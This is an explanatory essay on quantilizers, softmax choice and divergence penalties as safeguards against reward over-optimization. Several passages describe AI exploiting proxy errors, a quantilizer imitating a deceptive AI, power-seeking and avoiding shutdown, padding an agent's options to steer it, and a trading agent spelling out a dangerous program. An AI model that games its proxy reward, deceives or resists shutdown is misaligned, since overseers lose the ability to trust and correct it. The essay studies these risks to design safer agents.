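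Suppose γ produces a score above t with probability 1/t³, so a score above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that copies γ except that it gets such a score 1% of the time raises its average by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gets a score above a million once in 10,000 tries, its average rises by at least 100 and its divergence is only 0.003. When scores this high come from errors in the proxy, true value may not rise at all.

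The penalized objective then has no maximum, because Z is infinite for every β. Real systems have a finite number of possible outputs, so Kwa and colleagues ask whether scores behave like this over the range an agent can reach. Capping the proxy prevents the problem but can distort the goal. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

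A quantilizer avoids this failure. A score above a million is 100 trillion times as likely under the second policy as under γ, while a 0.01-quantilizer can make it at most 100 times as likely. But a quantilizer can still fail to improve true value. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, draws at random from all actions above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true value falls back to that of γ as the threshold rises, because a very high score then nearly always means a very large error.

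Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of true value. If the proxy score is true value V plus an error X, the softmax weight exp((V + X)/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Softmax therefore shifts the distribution of V as it would without the error, and true value keeps rising as β falls.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy equals V when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from actions with V between −1 and 1 and large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average true value tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because actions with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since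 even extreme selection raises average true value only to 1.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain why over-optimization has lowered true value in other experiments. They suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of true value.

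### Stronger penalties

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the policy's average probability ratio minus 1. Because it averages the ratios instead of their logarithms, large ratios increase it much more. For the policy that gets a score above a million once in 10,000 tries, the KL divergence is 0.003 and the chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion.

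If an agent maximizes expected U minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, its probability ratio is zero below some threshold score and rises linearly above it. With β = 1 in the ten-action example, the threshold is 6, and the agent takes a1 to a4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It averages 9, the same as the 0.3-quantilizer. It guarantees 7 against the cost bound, which is better than any softmax but below the quantilizer's 7.33.

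Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty allows probability ratios as high as roughly exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this to roughly 1 + R/β. With R/β = 10, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11. Their method changes one line of a standard training algorithm. They prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy the data cover well, under assumptions about the model and the data, including that the model can represent the ideal policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) obtains a similar limit for choosing among sampled answers.

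Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under γ. If we measure each gain over γ in standard deviations, then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)].

With r = 0.9 in the ten-action example, this guarantees a gain of 0.67 for the chi-squared agent, 0.61 for the 0.3-quantilizer, 0.59 for softmax and 0.29 for the maximizer. Designers would have to estimate the correlation from human judgments of actions drawn from γ. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over KL. The best true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the original model and 9.16 with no penalty.

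If the probability of a score above t were 1/t^1.5 instead of 1/t³, the variance of the scores would be infinite, and a policy could again get an unlimited average score with almost no chi-squared divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a broader family, the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α, and proves that limiting Rényi divergence rules out unlimited proxy reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

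KL divergence is the Rényi divergence with α = 1, and a cap on chi-squared divergence is equivalent to a cap on the Rényi divergence with α = 2. For α above 1, the best policy under such a cap multiplies the base probability of each action whose utility U is above a threshold t by a factor proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α − 1)). As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for every action above the threshold. The limiting policy is a quantilizer, and the corresponding divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the base probability.

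The right penalty therefore depends on what designers can show about hidden costs under γ. If they can bound only the average cost, they should quantilize. If they can also bound the average squared cost, a chi-squared penalty may allow a higher proxy score at the same risk. A KL penalty suits designers who can bound the average of exp(c/β), which a single rare disaster can make enormous.

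## Can softmax choice be explained by a hidden utility that varies?

A utility function that changes from one choice to the next can explain softmax, while a fixed one can do so only if all the actions tie for best. In a random utility model, an agent always takes the option it values most, but its valuation includes a random term that an observer can't see. Its choices therefore look random even though each one maximizes its utility at that moment. If softmax agents fit this description, they might be maximizers.

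*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces the idea of a hidden utility that varies to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 gave each option a normally distributed utility and assumed that people pick whichever comes out highest. With more than two options, normal noise gives no simple formula for the choice probabilities, but another kind of noise gives softmax exactly.

### Deriving softmax from hidden noise

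Suppose the agent values action a at

U(a) + β log γ(a) + β ε(a).

The first term is the proxy score, the second is a fixed bonus for actions that are likely under γ, and the third is the hidden term. Each time the agent chooses, it draws a new, independent ε for every action. Each ε has a Gumbel distribution, so it is below y with probability exp(−e^(−y)).

Dividing all the values by β doesn't change which is highest. If we write w(a) for γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β), the agent takes the action with the highest X(a) = log w(a) + ε(a). This is also the action with the lowest T(a) = exp(−X(a)), and the Gumbel formula gives

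probability that T(a) exceeds t = exp(−w(a) × t).

T(a) therefore behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate w(a), and the agent takes the action whose event happens first. The chance that a's event happens first is proportional to its rate, so the agent takes a with probability w(a) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

The fixed bonus on its own gave the agent no reason to randomize, so all the randomness comes from the hidden noise.

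Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, had already shown that some random utility model lies behind every rule of this form, in which an option's probability is proportional to a fixed weight. Their proof didn't construct the noise. According to McFadden, if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel distribution will do. (The survey calls it "Weibull", a name that statisticians now use for a different distribution.)

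Independent noise is a strong assumption when options resemble each other. McFadden imagines people who are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a second bicycle in another colour shouldn't win over anyone who wanted the pony, but with independent noise and equal average utilities, the pony's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The log γ bonus can correct this and keep the pony's share at 1/2 if γ gives the pony 1/2 and each bicycle 1/4.

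### What does the hidden utility establish?

For a single set of actions, every set of choice frequencies fits some random utility model. Suppose an agent adds 100 to the score of a1, a2 or a3, chosen at random each time, and then takes the action with the highest total. It will behave exactly like the 0.3-quantilizer. The quantilizer is therefore a maximizer only in a sense that applies to every agent.

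Random utility models make testable predictions about how choices change when the set of options changes. Suppose people choose between pairs of three objects, A, B and C. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of those three choices can't add up to more than 2. The models also predict that removing an option never makes another one less likely to be chosen, and quantilizers fail this test.

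Even when a model fits, we can't tell from the choice frequencies whether the agent is losing anything. Suppose the softmax agent in the ten-action example is trying to maximize U but misjudges the scores. With β = 1 it averages 9.42, while a more accurate agent would take a1 every time and get 10.

Now suppose the noise is a real change in taste, shifted so that it averages zero. Always taking a1 is still worth 10 on average. An agent that follows its tastes averages 10.46 because it takes a2 only when it values a2 more at that moment, so making its behaviour more predictable would leave it worse off.

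That gain of 0.46 is also softmax's lead over always taking a1 under the KL penalty. If we include the log γ bonus, each policy is worth exactly its penalized score. The KL penalty and the changing tastes therefore lead to the same choices with the same value, but the extra 0.46 comes from staying closer to γ under the penalty and from better outcomes under changing tastes.

McFadden points out that someone who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a random member of a population whose members have different but fixed tastes. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from a population in which nobody randomizes or loses anything.

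It can be hard to tell error from taste in people's choices, but the designers of an artificial agent know where its noise came from. They can implement softmax by adding a Gumbel random number to each action's score and choosing the action with the highest total. A large random number doesn't make an action's outcome any better, so judged by U, the noise is error, and the agent would score higher without it.

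Softmax's better guarantee on true value under the cost bound holds whether the agent randomizes deliberately or makes mistakes in reading its proxy, as long as the mistakes are independent of the hidden costs. An agent that misreads its proxy at random can therefore have a better worst-case guarantee than one that reads it perfectly.

### Randomizing on purpose

In a second family of models, the agent randomizes on purpose. *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (Machina, 1985) suggested that someone with stable preferences might like a mixture of two options better than either. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) built a general model on this idea. Its agent, which doesn't enjoy randomness for its own sake, considers every possible mixture of the available options and picks the one whose overall distribution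 of outcomes it likes best.

In one of their examples, an agent has two utility functions and values a lottery at the product of its two expected utilities. Suppose option A has expected utilities of 9 and 1, and option B has 1 and 9. Each is worth 9, but an equal mixture has expected utilities of 5 and 5, so it is worth 25. Strictly preferring a mixture to both of its components violates independence, but the agent still has a single fixed ranking of lotteries and always picks the highest.

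Now add an option C with expected utilities of 4.9 and 4.9, which is worth about 24. The agent ignores it and keeps mixing A and B. If B is removed, the agent takes C about 97% of the time and A 3%, because A was attractive mainly in combination with B. No random utility model allows A to be chosen less often after B is removed, since an option that is best by some utility function stays best when a rival is removed. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind has continuous preferences and strictly prefers some mixture to its parts, it must behave this way for some set of options.

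Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study agents that choose their probabilities to maximize

Σ P(a) × U(a) − Σ c(P(a)).

The cost c is strictly convex, so it rises faster as the agent puts more probability on one option. If c(p) is β × p log p, the agent follows softmax with equal base probabilities, as it does under a KL penalty. If c(p) is 5p², the agent in the ten-action example chooses as it does under the chi-squared penalty.

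An observer cannot tell from any record of softmax choices whether an agent is randomizing deliberately or maximizing a utility with hidden Gumbel noise. The two theories are not equivalent for every choice rule, because some random utility models have no equivalent cost function, and vice versa.

Fudenberg and colleagues give several interpretations of the cost. It might reflect a preference for mixtures, as in Machina's theory. It might be the effort of avoiding mistakes, similar to the effort of thinking that Ortega and Lee discuss. Or the agent might be unsure of its own true utility function and randomize to guard against a malevolent opponent who chooses that function. This last interpretation is very close to the case for quantilizers, except that a quantilizer's designers are the ones who are unsure.

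### Asking the same question three times

Changing tastes and deliberate randomizing could each explain why people often give different answers when asked the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate the two explanations by repeating questions in a row. Tastes that drift with mood or information should hardly change between one repetition and the next, but people who randomize deliberately would still vary their answers.

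They asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between pairs of lotteries whose payoffs depended on the roll of a fair four-sided die. In the first part, repetitions of the same question were far apart, and the students didn't know about them. Later, the students answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, after being told they would. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so students couldn't spread their risk by choosing different lotteries in different rounds.

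When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. When the repetitions came in a row, 71% still did. Nearly all the switching was on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. When this question was repeated in a row, 48% of the students gave different answers. The gap in expected value between two lotteries explained little of the switching, so indifference doesn't account for it.

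In the first part, students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer choose between the lotteries with a coin flip, and 29% paid at least once. By the averaging argument, someone who maximizes expected utility with whatever tastes they have at that moment should never pay. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of the students who had varied their consecutive answers said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

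61% of the students switched in both parts in a way that fits deliberate randomization. Another 23% switched only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits drifting tastes or mistakes, and 6% never switched. In shorter follow-up experiments, half the participants varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher, 34% did when choosing between payments at different times, and 42% did when dividing money between people.

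The switching alone doesn't rule out random utility. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes tastes stay fixed across consecutive questions, whereas the Gumbel model draws new noise for every choice. The paid coin flips and the students' own explanations are better evidence that some of the randomness was deliberate, but only a minority paid, and people's accounts of their motives can be unreliable.

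In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023, *Ranges of Randomization*) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other gradually improved. On every line, people could take either option or explicitly choose to randomize. Most people randomized in most of the questions, over wide ranges of values. This is strong evidence that many people want to randomize, though it doesn't show that they are wise to.

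### Which model does a quantilizer resemble?

A quantilizer most resembles an agent with perturbed utility and a cost that rises unusually abruptly. For the 0.3-quantilizer in the ten-action example, c(p) is zero up to a probability of 1/3 and infinite above it. This cost expresses Taylor's cap on each action's probability. Fudenberg and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case because it requires a strictly convex cost that is the same for every option, whereas a quantilizer's cost is flat up to the cap, and the cap varies with γ(a).

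A quantilizer behaves like a student who pays for a coin flip, but the student wants the mixture and the quantilizer does not. It ranks options by proxy score, so it would rate a1 above a coin flip between a1 and a3. It randomizes because its designers, who do prefer the mixture, built it to do so.

How hard a choice is depends on the standard used to value the options. The students' easiest question offered 98 tokens for certain or 103 for certain, and nobody varied their answer in either part of the experiment. Judged by the proxy, choosing between a1 and a2 is just as easy. But the choice is hard for designers who care about true value and know only the cost bound, because either action could have the hidden cost of 5.

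## Do quantilizers respond to irrelevant options?

Adding ten useless actions to a maximizer's options doesn't change what it chooses. A quantilizer can change how often it takes the old actions, even if it never takes the new ones. Economists call the requirement that useless options make no difference "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This is different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries rather than adding options.

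### Three versions of the requirement

For choices without randomness, the usual version is condition alpha, named by the economist Amartya Sen. An agent that picks an option from a long menu must also pick it from any shorter menu that still contains it. A maximizer satisfies this condition, because the best of twenty actions is also the best of any ten that include it. Minimax regret violates it, because in the earlier example it picked A from a menu of A, B and C, but picked B when C was missing.

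In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on the ratios between choice probabilities. If an agent chooses one option twice as often as another on one menu, it must do so on every menu that contains both. When every option has some chance of being chosen, this holds if and only if each option has a fixed weight and the agent chooses in proportion to the weights.

Regularity, a weaker condition, requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Luce's axiom implies regularity, because the new option's weight only increases the total that the agent divides each weight by. Every random utility model also satisfies regularity.

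*'Regular' Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference* (Dasgupta and Pattanaik, 2004) treats regularity as a rationality condition and shows that it follows from the weak axiom. Under that axiom, a change of menu can raise the probability of a group of remaining options by no more than the total probability of the removed options. So if the change removes nothing, no existing option's probability can rise.

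### Adding ten worthless actions

Suppose we add ten actions, b1 to b10, to the ten-action example. Each new action has a proxy score of 0, and γ now gives each of the twenty actions a probability of 0.05. The top 0.3 of γ then contains six actions instead of three.

| Action | 0.3-quantilizer, ten actions | 0.3-quantilizer, twenty actions |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 1/3 each | 1/6 each |
| a4, a5, a6 | 0 | 1/6 each |
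| a7 to a10 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 to b10 | not available | 0 |

The quantilizer never takes a worthless action, but its average proxy score falls from 9 to 7.5. The probability of a4 rises from 0 to 1/6, which violates regularity, so no random utility model fits both columns. Luce's axiom also fails, because the quantilizer used to take a1 but never a4, and now takes them equally often.

The change occurs because Taylor's cap on a1 is γ(a1)/q. Halving γ(a1) lowers the cap from 1/3 to 1/6, so the agent has to go further down the list to use up its probability. More generally, if worthless actions take a share w of γ and the old actions shrink in proportion, the agent chooses among the old actions as if its fraction were q/(1 − w), which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At w = 0.7 the agent samples from the original γ, and above that it starts taking worthless actions too.

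A fixed cutoff would avoid this. An agent that samples from γ among actions scoring at least 8 takes a1, a2 and a3 with probability 1/3 each on both menus. But on the longer menu, its probability of taking a1 is 6.67 times the probability under γ, and a 0.3-quantilizer can't exceed a ratio of 3.33. When γ changes this much, an agent can't keep both its old choices and its old limit on this ratio.

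### Softmax and duplicates

Softmax passes the same test. With β = 1, the ten worthless actions lower the probability of a1 by only about 0.02 percentage points, and a1 remains 2.72 times as likely as a2. Softmax satisfies Luce's axiom as long as the relative weights in γ stay the same.

It is less clear that an agent should satisfy Luce's axiom, as McFadden's example of the pony and bicycles showed. The economist Gerard Debreu gave an earlier example in 1960, in which a listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5. If the shop adds an equally good recording of the same symphony, the probability of choosing Debussy falls to 3/7 under Luce's axiom, so the listener becomes more likely to choose Beethoven. Later writers retold the example with a commuter who can drive or take a red bus, and is then also offered a blue bus.

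Quantilizers also have this problem, sometimes more severely. Suppose the list contains three extra copies of a1 and γ gives all thirteen entries equal probability. Softmax then does a1 87% of the time instead of 63%. The four copies of a1 have 4/13 of the probability under γ, or about 31%, so the 0.3-quantilizer does a1 every time. These increases don't violate regularity, because no single entry on the list has become more likely. Copies of a bad action also affect the quantilizer much more than softmax. With 50 extra copies of a10, the quantilizer does a10 half the time, while softmax does so 0.4% of the time.

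Splitting the original action's share of γ among its copies fixes this for both rules, as it did for McFadden's bicycles. But someone has to decide which entries count as the same action, which is harder for near-copies than for exact ones.

When actions tie, their order in the list can also matter. Suppose a3 and a4 both score 8 and the slice has room for only one of them. If the agent breaks ties by position, a3 gets probability 1/3 and a4 gets none. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define quantilizers so that tied actions at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to γ, so a3 and a4 would each get 1/6 regardless of order.

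### Has the evidence changed, or only the menu?

An extra option can be informative even if the chooser would never pick it. Luce and Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who can have salmon or steak. Unsure of the cook, he orders salmon. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he concludes that the restaurant must be good and switches to steak. His switch violates condition alpha, but it seems reasonable given what he learned about the restaurant.

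A change in γ can be informative in the same way. Suppose γ describes how experienced operators use a machine with ten buttons, and someone adds ten more that do nothing. If the operators start pressing the new buttons half the time, they may know of some danger in the original ten. An agent that becomes more cautious in response is learning from them. If γ changed only because a programmer listed all twenty buttons and gave each the same probability, the agent learns nothing from the change.

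We can use the cost bound to separate these cases. Suppose the designers know that the ten new actions are harmless and that the hidden costs of the old ones still add up to at most 5. The average hidden cost under γ is then at most 0.25, so k has halved along with γ(a1). Demski and Garrabrant describe choosing a tolerable level of expected error r and setting q to k/r. With r = 1.67, q is 0.3 on the short menu and 0.15 on the long one. A 0.15-quantilizer still takes a1, a2 and a3 with probability 1/3 each and guarantees 7.33. Designers who leave q at 0.3 guarantee only 6.67, with no compensating benefit.

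Now suppose the designers know only that the average hidden cost under the *new* γ is at most 0.5. The hidden costs of the twenty actions could then total 10, all of it on a1. The best guarantee is now 6, and a 0.2-quantilizer achieves it by choosing a1 to a4 with equal probability. The probability of a4 has risen from 0 to 1/4, which is justified because the designers now know less about a1.

So the objection is right about a quantilizer whose designers fix q once and then let γ depend on how someone lists the actions. But a sensible rule need not be regular. Suppose a useful new action, a0, scores 14, and the hidden costs of all eleven actions still add up to at most 5. The best guarantee is now 9.5, which the agent gets by taking a0 and a1 half the time each. Adding a0 has raised the probability of a1 from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the designers have updated q and learned nothing new about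 a1. The agent takes a1 partly to limit its exposure to a0's hidden cost, and a2 and a3 no longer score high enough to be worth including. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' agents violate regularity for a similar reason.

### Where could a trusted γ come from?

The source of γ therefore matters, and Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems with quantilizers. The obvious approach is to learn γ from people. Adding buttons that do nothing barely changes what most people do, so the padding problem nearly disappears. If people press the useless buttons 1% of the time, the 0.3-quantilizer acts as if q were 0.303.

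People aren't perfectly regular, though. Marketing researchers have found that shoppers are often more likely to buy a product when the shop also displays a slightly worse version of it. So a γ learned from one menu may be inaccurate for another, and designers can't always correct it by scaling down the old probabilities proportionally.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI alignment forum, considers how one might build a quantilizer from a language model. Developers would train the model on human writing, tell it that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and have it describe a plan. The quantilizer would draw many plans and keep one of the best. One problem is that a bad person who believes they are good would also fit the prompt. Asking for an extremely capable person gives better plans but moves the base distribution γ further from ordinary behaviour.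 For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose brilliant invention makes engineered pandemics easier.

Selecting among many samples adds a different risk. The best plan might come from an imitation of a biologist more capable than any who exists, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist. A 0.001-quantilizer could make a plan from such an AI a thousand times as likely, and would need about a thousand samples to return each plan. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

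A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour, in cases where that behaviour is safe and the task needs only mild selection. They were never supposed to make generative models safer. This seems right, and it means the quality of γ matters more than the choice of q. The commenter expected more trouble from unsafe training data than from the filtering, and suggested that developers could reduce the compute needed at run time by training a second model on the filtered plans.

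Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that the typical work in that data gradually improves. The model could then produce biology that is only fairly good by the new standard but better than the best human work. But this also changes the distribution that people trusted. If a 0.3-quantilizer in the ten-action example replaces γ with its own choices, the new γ contains only a1, a2 and a3. Its top 0.3 is a1 alone, so the agent becomes a maximizer after one replacement. The post's author doubted that gradual change would help much, since a series of small steps could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

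### Padding the menu on purpose

Someone who can add entries to the list can manipulate the agent without trading with it, unlike the seller in a money pump. A competitor could add worthless actions to make the agent less effective, or three copies of a1 to make it do a1 every time. The agent might add such entries itself if it writes its own list and γ is uniform over that list, since Taylor's caps prevent this only when the agent can't alter γ.

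Learning γ from people makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. Someone could publish large amounts of text that recommends a harmful plan. If the plan ranks first and makes up 1% of γ, the quantilizer chooses it 3.3% of the time with q = 0.3, and always with q = 0.01. The cost bound accounts for this only if the designers measure k after the manipulation.

### When γ is uniform over outcomes

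Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on power-seeking shows how much a uniform γ can matter. Power-seeking here means keeping options open, for example by staying alive. Earlier work had shown that most reward functions give a maximizer reason to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for many other decision rules, including softmax, best-of-n sampling, and quantilizing with a γ that is uniform over outcomes.

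Their main example is a simplified version of Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills him if he goes left and he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in two of them and survival in the other four. A quantilizer with q = 1/3 does the same, since the top third of the outcomes is just the best one. With q = 2/3, it picks at random between the top two outcomes, so it always survives in the two cases where death ranks last and is equally likely to live or die in the other four.

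The theorem generalizes this count. Roughly, if n times as many outcomes require survival as don't, then for any list of utilities, at least n times as many assignments make the agent favour survival as make it favour death. Softening the agent's choice doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on maximizing. By symmetry, each of the three outcomes has an average probability of 1/3 over the six assignments, whether the agent maximizes, quantilizes or even minimizes utility. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so the average probability of survival is 2/3.

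This is the duplicate problem on a larger scale. A uniform γ favours whatever has the most entries, and survival has more entries than death. The result also depends on listing outcomes rather than actions, since Pac-Man would soon die if his moves were chosen at random. Turner and Tadepalli observe that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

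The theorem counts every assignment equally, so we can infer less from it about the utility functions that designers would actually choose. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that it doesn't prove people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how much such theorems, including theirs, bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's survival.

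It also doesn't cover the quantilizer Taylor had in mind, whose γ comes from human behaviour and isn't uniform. If people rarely resist an instruction to stop work, Taylor's caps limit how often a quantilizer that learned from those people resists, no matter how many outcomes resistance would make possible. That protection depends on which people the designers copy, and in which situations. People who play Pac-Man nearly always run from the ghost, so an agent that learned from their play how to respond to being switched off would learn to avoid it.

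## Should a quantilizer randomize at each step or over whole plans?

Taylor's caps limit how often a quantilizer takes any single action, but most tasks require a long series of actions. An agent can quantilize each action separately, or it can rank whole series of actions and quantilize once. If the steps don't affect one another, a maximizer does the same thing whether it chooses actions one at a time or as a series, because the best series consists of the best action at each step. For a quantilizer, the two methods give different results, and the difference grows quickly with the number of steps.

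### Two unconnected games

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and γ makes every number equally likely. With q = 0.125, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes pairs ranks them by total score and keeps the top eighth, which is every pair that adds up to at least 1.5.

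Under γ, both numbers are above 0.875 with probability 1/64. The first agent always names such a pair, so if only those pairs have a hidden cost, its expected hidden cost is 64 times that of γ. The second agent names such a pair with probability 1/8, so its expected hidden cost is eight times that of γ, the most its cap allows.

The first agent takes more risk but averages a total score of 1.875, against 1.667 for the second. It could reduce its ratio for pairs to 8 by using q = 0.354 in each game, since 0.354 × 0.354 is about 0.125, but it would then average only 1.646. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, no rule that keeps the ratio for pairs at or below 8 can average a higher score than quantilizing over pairs.

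### When the harm is in the pattern

Over T steps, an agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a series of actions (1/q)^T times as likely as γ does. For q = 0.3 and T = 10, that is about 169,000 times.

Suppose a1 in the ten-action example means skipping a safety check, which is harmless once but disastrous ten times in a row. People who skip a tenth of their checks at random will skip ten in a row about once in 10 billion tries. The 0.3-quantilizer, if it randomizes at each step, skips a third of its checks, so it will skip ten in a row about once in 59,000 tries. If it quantilized whole ten-step plans instead, it would do so at most once in 3 billion tries.

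This danger disappears if hidden costs add up across steps, so that a pair of actions (a, b) costs c(a) + c(b). The expected total cost is then the sum of the expected costs of the steps, even if the actions are correlated. Each step's expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, so the same bound holds for the total. In the two games, the first agent's expected cost would be at most 8 times that of γ, instead of 64 times.

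Taylor showed how badly this assumption can fail using the example of an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. Under γ, buying and selling are equally likely. Unknown to the designers, another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer will run that AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so designers who assume that costs add up across trades would conclude that the trading AI is at most twice as costly as random trading. But the harm depends on the entire sequence of trades, and γ would almost never produce the dangerous one.

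The story is a counterexample to the assumption, but Taylor did not think separate quantilizing would actually produce such a file. The scores of individual trades would have to match the bits of the program by an extraordinary coincidence. Taylor thought quantilizing each step separately is usually safe, and left open whether some condition on hidden costs could permit it while ruling out the malicious trader. One suggestion was to guard only against cost functions that a computer could evaluate efficiently and learn from examples. This would make training more practical, but a cost that applies to a single million-bit string is very hard to learn from examples.

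The table shows how much the additive assumption matters when an agent faces the ten-action example ten times and its proxy scores add up. The hidden cost of a ten-step plan averages at most 5 under γ, or k = 0.5 per step.

| Rule | Average proxy score | Guarantee if costs add up | Guarantee if a pattern can carry the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating γ | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3-quantilizer at each step | 90 | 73 | about −847,000 |
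| 0.61-quantilizer over whole plans | 61 | 54 | 53 |

If the cost can come from a pattern of actions, 53 is the best possible guarantee, and an agent that quantilizes each step separately can do no better than imitate γ. Quantilizing over whole plans is safe but achieves little. Good and bad actions tend to balance out over a long plan, so even the top 30% of ten-step plans average only about 6.6 per step. For 100-step plans the average is about 5.8, compared with 5.5 for imitation.

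Designers therefore have to estimate how long a harmful pattern of actions could last. For example, they might quantilize a trading agent's plans one day at a time if they are confident that no harm depends on the combination of its actions over several days.

### Limiting which states the agent visits

Even when costs are additive, quantilizing each step separately can be unsafe if actions change the situations the agent faces later. Suppose γ moves a robot one step left or right with equal probability, and the proxy slightly favours moving right. A quantilizer with q = 5/6 moves right 60% of the time, so its probability ratio at each step is only 1.2. After 100 steps, though, the robot is at least 30 steps to the right of its start about 18% of the time, compared with 0.18% under γ. If there is a cliff there, the robot is about a hundred times as likely to reach it under the quantilizer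 as under γ.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because a small change to those probabilities in one state can make bad states much more likely later. Penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

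Kosoy's extension of quantilization deals with this by limiting how often the agent visits each state. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a model in which there are finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a proxy reward U(s) and an unknown penalty p(s) that is never negative. Let z(s) be the share of time the agent spends in s, and zγ(s) the share under γ, with later times usually counting for less. If the average penalty under γ is at most k, the agent's guarantee is

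Σ z(s) × U(s) − k × (the largest value of z(s)/zγ(s)).

This is the formula for a single choice with visits in place of actions.

The best policy under this formula doesn't need to depend on history. We can replace any policy that does with one that depends only on the time and the current state, and takes each action as often as the original did on average at that time and in that state. Both policies start in the same place, so they have the same probability of reaching each state at every later step. The guarantee depends only on these probabilities, so it is unchanged. Kosoy proves that if the agent discounts geometrically, meaning that each step counts a fixed fraction of the one before, it can also ignore the time and use the same action probabilities whenever it is in a given state.

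An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Kosoy's agent generally has to randomize to spread its visits across states. It also can't sample from a top fraction of states, because the transitions may make it impossible to visit states in the proportions this would require.

Nevertheless, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Imagine that an opponent chooses the penalties first. The agent then faces an ordinary decision process with known rewards, U(s) − p(s). By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, letting the opponent go first doesn't change the guarantee. If λ is the discount factor and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, the opponent minimizes the value of the starting state, subject to

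W(s) ≥ (1 − λ) × [U(s) − p(s)] + λ × Σ T(s′|s, a) × W(s′)

for every state and action. Here W(s) is the value of being in s, and the penalties must respect the bound k. All these conditions are linear, so standard methods solve them quickly. Kosoy concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization.

The result depends on describing the states in enough detail. In Taylor's story, the harm depends on the file of trades, so the state must include the whole file. The number of possible files doubles with every trade, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states becomes impractical when there are many trades.

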